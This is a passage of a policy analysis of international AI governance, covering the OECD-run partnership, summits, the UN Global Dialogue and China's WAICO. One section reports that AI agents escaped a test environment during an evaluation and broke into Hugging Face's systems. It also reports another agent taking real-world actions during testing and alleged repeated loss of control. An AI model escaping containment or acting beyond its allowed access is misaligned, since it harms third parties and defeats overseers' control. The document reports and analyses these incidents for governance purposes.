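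The catalogue lists tools and metrics for developers and evaluators. It offers the clearest example of the OECD working with an institute. The OECD says it held a panel on open-source tools at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 with the UK AI Security Institute, the French developer Mistral and others, and invited people to submit tools for the catalogue.

### How the partnership uses the summits

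India's technology ministry hosted the partnership's Council meeting on 20 February, alongside the same summit. OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026) lists a contribution to the summit's "Trusted AI Commons" among the ministers' priorities, along with expanding the tools catalogue. The co-chairs' summary does not specify what the partnership will contribute or by when.

The arrangement gives the partnership an audience well beyond its own members and gives the summit a permanent staff to continue some of its work afterwards. The permanent staff matters because, as Velasco and colleagues found, the summits still rely on informal structures, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat. They think this limits the summits' long-term effect on policy, even though governments have already announced hosts through 2028.

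They recommend a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas, two tracks of participation and separate technical meetings, so that growing public events do not displace work on the most advanced AI. The OECD could run such a secretariat, as it does for the partnership. Governments outside the partnership, including China, would have reason to object, and a future host might not want to give up control of its agenda. Supplying individual projects is easier, but it leaves the partnership dependent on each host's interest in them.

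### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Incident Database, which is separate from the OECD, dates the incident to 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

The OECD's monitor recorded the event quickly but more than once. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) appeared on 20 July, the day before OpenAI came forward. By 28 July the monitor had at least five entries for the same break-in. One of them, *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears*, dates it to 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement. Each entry carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The monitor can alert a government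 to an event within days, but counting its entries as separate incidents would overstate the number of incidents.

Finding out what had happened required access to OpenAI. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research worked at the company for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their access depended on the company's consent, and neither the OECD nor the UN Panel has the power to demand such access.

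The American and British institutes could test OpenAI's models under their existing agreements, but a voluntary agreement is a weak basis for investigating a company after something has gone wrong. Testing also carries risks. The UK AISI reported a separate case in which an agent took real-world actions during one of its own evaluations. The institute called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new" and published a technical report. A tester's own public account is much better evidence than a summary of press coverage, and the OECD could encourage other institutes to publish similar reports.

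The companies handled the immediate response. Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems and had begun reconstructing events before it and OpenAI made contact, according to OpenAI's account in SecurityBrief UK. OpenAI tightened its controls and halted development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), and no international body could have ordered the pause.

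Public authorities with legal powers then responded. OpenAI had disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office, according to Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the company's voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent a formal request for information. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Herbosch thinks this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

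California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up profits from those the state considers risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the court forces the company to hand over those details, the case could reveal incidents that the press never reported and that the OECD's monitor therefore could not have found.

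## Membership and political authority in the UN dialogue and China's new organisation

The companies and public authorities that dealt with the Hugging Face break-in were American or European, although people all over the world use the same developers' models. Membership of the main AI initiatives has also been narrow. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN Advisory Body looked at seven initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of them, while only seven countries took part in all of them. The initiatives included the OECD AI Principles and a GPAI ministerial declaration from before the merger.

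Since then the UN has opened a forum to all its members, and China has founded an organisation that it presents as open to any sovereign state. The partnership has admitted only two new members.

### What governments kept from the Advisory Body's report

The Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments agreed to both in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital cooperation that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. The Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025 through resolution 79/325.

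Governments dropped two proposals that would have given the UN more power. Under one, the UN Secretariat would have managed a capacity-building fund to help poorer countries get the skills, data and computing power they need to use and develop AI. The other would have created a UN body to coordinate technical standards. According to Kerry and colleagues, governments instead called for "international partnerships" on capacity-building and asked existing standards organisations to work together.

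The disagreement over the fund was partly about who should be in charge. In 2024 the US government announced a $100 million programme to widen access to AI. Of this, $30 million would come from foreign aid and the rest from AI companies, in money or credits. China wanted capacity-building to stay within the UN system, where member states decide.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, now wants a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing, as Graylin, Triolo and colleagues report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. He also said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported training network. But the fund would need support in the General Assembly, which did not back the earlier version.

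### The first Global Dialogue

The UN Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society took part. The agenda covered the opportunities of AI, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights and oversight.

The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations beforehand. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A country with no advanced AI developer and few data centres can do little to make frontier models safer but has a lot to gain from access to them, so the ranking doesn't necessarily mean that governments care little about safety. Only governments vote in the General Assembly, so a UN forum that offered nothing on capacity-building would struggle to keep their support.

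The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Her speech was milder than her government's position in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The US government is evidently willing to attend a UN discussion but is unlikely to accept UN rules.

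The Dialogue's future is uncertain. Its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the UN Scientific Panel has three years. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. His successor cannot abolish the Dialogue, because it rests on an Assembly resolution, but could give it less priority, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out.

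The OECD's only known contribution to the Dialogue is its April submission.

### How the partnership reaches beyond its members

Only Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined the partnership since the merger, both in February 2026. Malta adds little geographical range because most EU countries were already members. Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus and Romania are the only ones still outside. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists one African member, Senegal, and one from Southeast Asia, Singapore.

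Saudi Arabia's accession is more revealing because candidates must show that they advance responsible AI "grounded in human rights". The country is an absolute monarchy with no national elections. Its data and AI authority is leading the accession, which Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) describes as part of the kingdom's efforts to shape global AI governance. According to the OECD, ministers and heads of delegation welcomed both new members at the February meeting, and members still aim to expand further "on the basis of shared values". The published summary does not mention how they assessed Saudi Arabia against the human rights condition.

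Members may have considered Saudi Arabia's AI policies but not its wider record, or they may have applied the condition loosely to bring in a wealthy country that is investing heavily in AI. Either way, the condition is evidently a matter of political judgement, and a future applicant with a poor human rights record can now cite Saudi Arabia as a precedent.

The partnership also works with non-members on the AI Policy Toolkit, which means it can reach countries that may never join. These countries can influence a tool they might use, but they have no vote on the partnership's work programme or budget. They therefore have much less say than India and Brazil, which take part on an equal footing.

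### Who has joined WAICO

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, ten days after the Global Dialogue opened. Under the agreement, WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation that upholds the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It will not be part of the UN, although Guterres attended the signing ceremony.

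The first signatories included ten African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia, Cuba and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, as CCTV News reported in *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement, WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

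At least 13 of WAICO's 38 members are African, compared with one of the partnership's 46. At least five WAICO members are in Southeast Asia, including Indonesia, Vietnam and, according to TV BRICS's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation* (2026), Malaysia. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were right that no Western country had signed, but they also said that few African countries had joined, which the membership figures appear to contradict.

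At least two members of the partnership, Brazil and Serbia, have signed the WAICO agreement. Serbia hosted the partnership's first Council meeting after the merger. Brazil attended the G7's Évian summit as a guest a month before signing. *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (Silva, 2026) describes Brazil's membership of WAICO as a hedge between the United States and China. The partnership's joining conditions do not rule out membership of another organisation, so neither country has had to choose between the partnership and WAICO.

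The US government may want countries to choose between international AI initiatives. In June 2026, 35 countries including the United States signed an American-led statement on AI opportunity. The State Department then drafted a letter warning the signatories against joining overlapping initiatives, on the grounds that a country in every group really belongs to none. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), the department had not sent the letter by mid-August, and the draft did not name China or WAICO.

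Such a warning would be awkward for some governments. In June, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, and three weeks later it signed the WAICO agreement. A country that needs American chips but uses free Chinese models has good reason to maintain relations with both suppliers.

### What WAICO offers

So far, WAICO's main attraction is help with capacity-building, which governments ranked first in the UN consultations. At the Shanghai conference that followed the signing, President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. That is 1,000 places a year, or an average of fewer than ten for each developing country.

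Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought WAICO was more about appearances than firm commitments. They also suggested that China had done more for capacity-building by releasing AI models that anyone can download than through diplomacy. This is plausible because a developer in Tanzania can adapt a Chinese model today without waiting for WAICO to agree a budget.

Graylin offers two readings of WAICO's relationship with the UN. In the competitive reading, China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. In the complementary reading, WAICO's training, computing and data programmes resemble those of the proposed UN fund, so the two could work together. He thinks the competitive reading is right about China's intentions and the complementary reading is right about the substance of the work.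 He therefore recommends that Western governments seek observer status and help develop evaluation standards.

Seeking observer status at WAICO seems sensible, provided that it admits observers on useful terms. A government would learn more about how WAICO makes decisions by attending its meetings than by boycotting them, and observer status would not commit it to anything WAICO adopts.

### Scoring fifteen institutions

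Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a draft from June, tried to measure how WAICO differs from existing bodies. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They coded fifteen institutions and instruments on who can join, how developed their machinery is and which principles they emphasise. They gave each principle a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and combined five of them into an index:

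orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score indicates more emphasis on rights and safety, and a positive score more emphasis on sovereignty and development. The researchers also scored membership from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body. They scored machinery by giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

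| | Orientation | Breadth of membership (0–1) | Machinery (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO's Recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| GPAI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| OECD AI Principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |

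Guey and colleagues conclude from these scores that no established multilateral body combines universal membership, a focus on development and the absence of a values test, and that WAICO would be the first to do so.

The broad contrast between WAICO and GPAI is convincing, but the index is skewed towards positive scores. It adds three principles and subtracts two, so it runs from −2 to +3, and a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1. A positive score therefore does not always mean that a body puts development ahead of rights.

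The claim that WAICO is unique also depends on where the researchers set the cutoff. UNESCO's Recommendation is universal and scores +1.0, only half a point below China's 2023 initiative. Half a point is the smallest step on the scale, so a different judgement about one principle could give the two the same score. Guey and colleagues have published their scores and data for others to check, but have not yet tested whether independent coders would reach the same results.

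Another problem is that they scored GPAI from its 2020 founding statement, which refers to shared democratic values, and treated the OECD AI Principles as a separate case. The partnership has since brought the two together, set new joining conditions and admitted Saudi Arabia. Researchers coding it now might still classify it as a body that selects members by their values, but with less confidence.

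WAICO's score is based on Chinese proposals that other governments had not yet negotiated. Promises of openness are easy to make at that stage, as the researchers partly acknowledge when they note that early declarations tend to be broad. The July agreement makes the low score for machinery out of date. It also commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, which include promoting respect for human rights, so WAICO is not quite as free of values as the coding suggests, at least on paper.

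Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO's members would be mainly developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, that few would also belong to GPAI, and that joining would carry no political condition. The membership so far fits the first two predictions. Brazil and Serbia are exceptions because they belong to both organisations, and even this small overlap could still matter because Brazil is such a large country.

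### One agency or many forums

Guterres and three founders of OpenAI (Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) have called for an AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A single agency could apply the same rules everywhere and concentrate expertise that small governments cannot afford. It could also discourage developers from moving to wherever the rules are weakest.

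Kerry and colleagues argue that centralising would be premature because AI changes quickly, and bureaucracy and rivalry between the United States and China could bog down a large organisation. They prefer a "network of networks", in which small groups of like-minded countries move first, others build on their work, and the remaining forums can continue if one fails. One of their main examples is the spread of the Hiroshima code from the G7 to a wider group of governments. They also consider the IAEA a poor model because nuclear energy, unlike AI, was never a general-purpose technology.

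Kerry and colleagues' comparison with the internet is weaker. Data can take another route when a cable fails because networks share technical protocols. Governments have no equivalent, so a commitment that fails in one forum may not reappear in another. Kerry and colleagues also show that the internet's hubs cluster in rich countries, and AI governance has a similar pattern. They recognise this and want wider participation, but a network that starts with the G7 still leaves most countries responding to texts that others have written.

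Having many forums also takes money and staff time. In *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence*, Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg (2025) coded more than a hundred institutions. According to Guey and colleagues, the paper found that these were concentrated in Europe, with no hierarchy and only weak specialisation by function. Weak specialisation suggests that many bodies do similar work. Some duplication is useful as insurance, but a small ministry may have to send the same few officials to every forum.

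States can also take an issue to whichever forum suits them, a practice known as forum shopping. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) argue in *Fragmentation and the future* that a central body might prevent this, but that a choice of forums can let governments get around a deadlock. They also warn that locking in a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation. They conclude that a central body could work well if it were well designed and covered a coherent set of issues.

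An IAEA for all of AI looks out of reach for now, because the United States has rejected centralised control and the leading developers are American, but there is still room for something narrower. Several people Graylin spoke to in Shanghai supported, unprompted, a common international standard for safety evaluation, possibly linked to the UN. Safety testing is a more coherent subject than AI as a whole, and governments could agree on a standard without giving an agency the right to inspect their companies.

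### The UN as coordinator

One speaker in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said the UN could most plausibly act as the conductor of an orchestra, coordinating existing bodies without creating new frameworks. The Geneva meeting produced a similar proposal called the "Dialogue of Dialogues". Chatham House describes it as a way to connect existing initiatives and make their rules easier to use together, without creating a global regulator. It would include a partnerships hub for sharing knowledge.

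Costa Rica, a member of both the OECD and the partnership, suggested in Geneva that countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. According to Chatham House, this could mean shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests that work in several languages. Governments could build on the OECD's widely used definition of AI and its common definitions of AI incidents.

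Countries outside the OECD may hesitate to adopt even useful definitions if they did not negotiate them. The UN could help by letting all 193 members discuss and amend the definitions, though every amendment would risk creating a second version alongside the one in the Council of Europe's treaty. The UN cannot make the OECD, the G7 or WAICO follow its lead. Chatham House expects the Dialogue of Dialogues to do most for countries outside the rivalry between the United States and China, but warns that poor handling could fragment AI governance further. Unless the General Assembly extends the mandate, those countries have one more meeting, in May 2027, to settle how the Dialogue of Dialogues would work.
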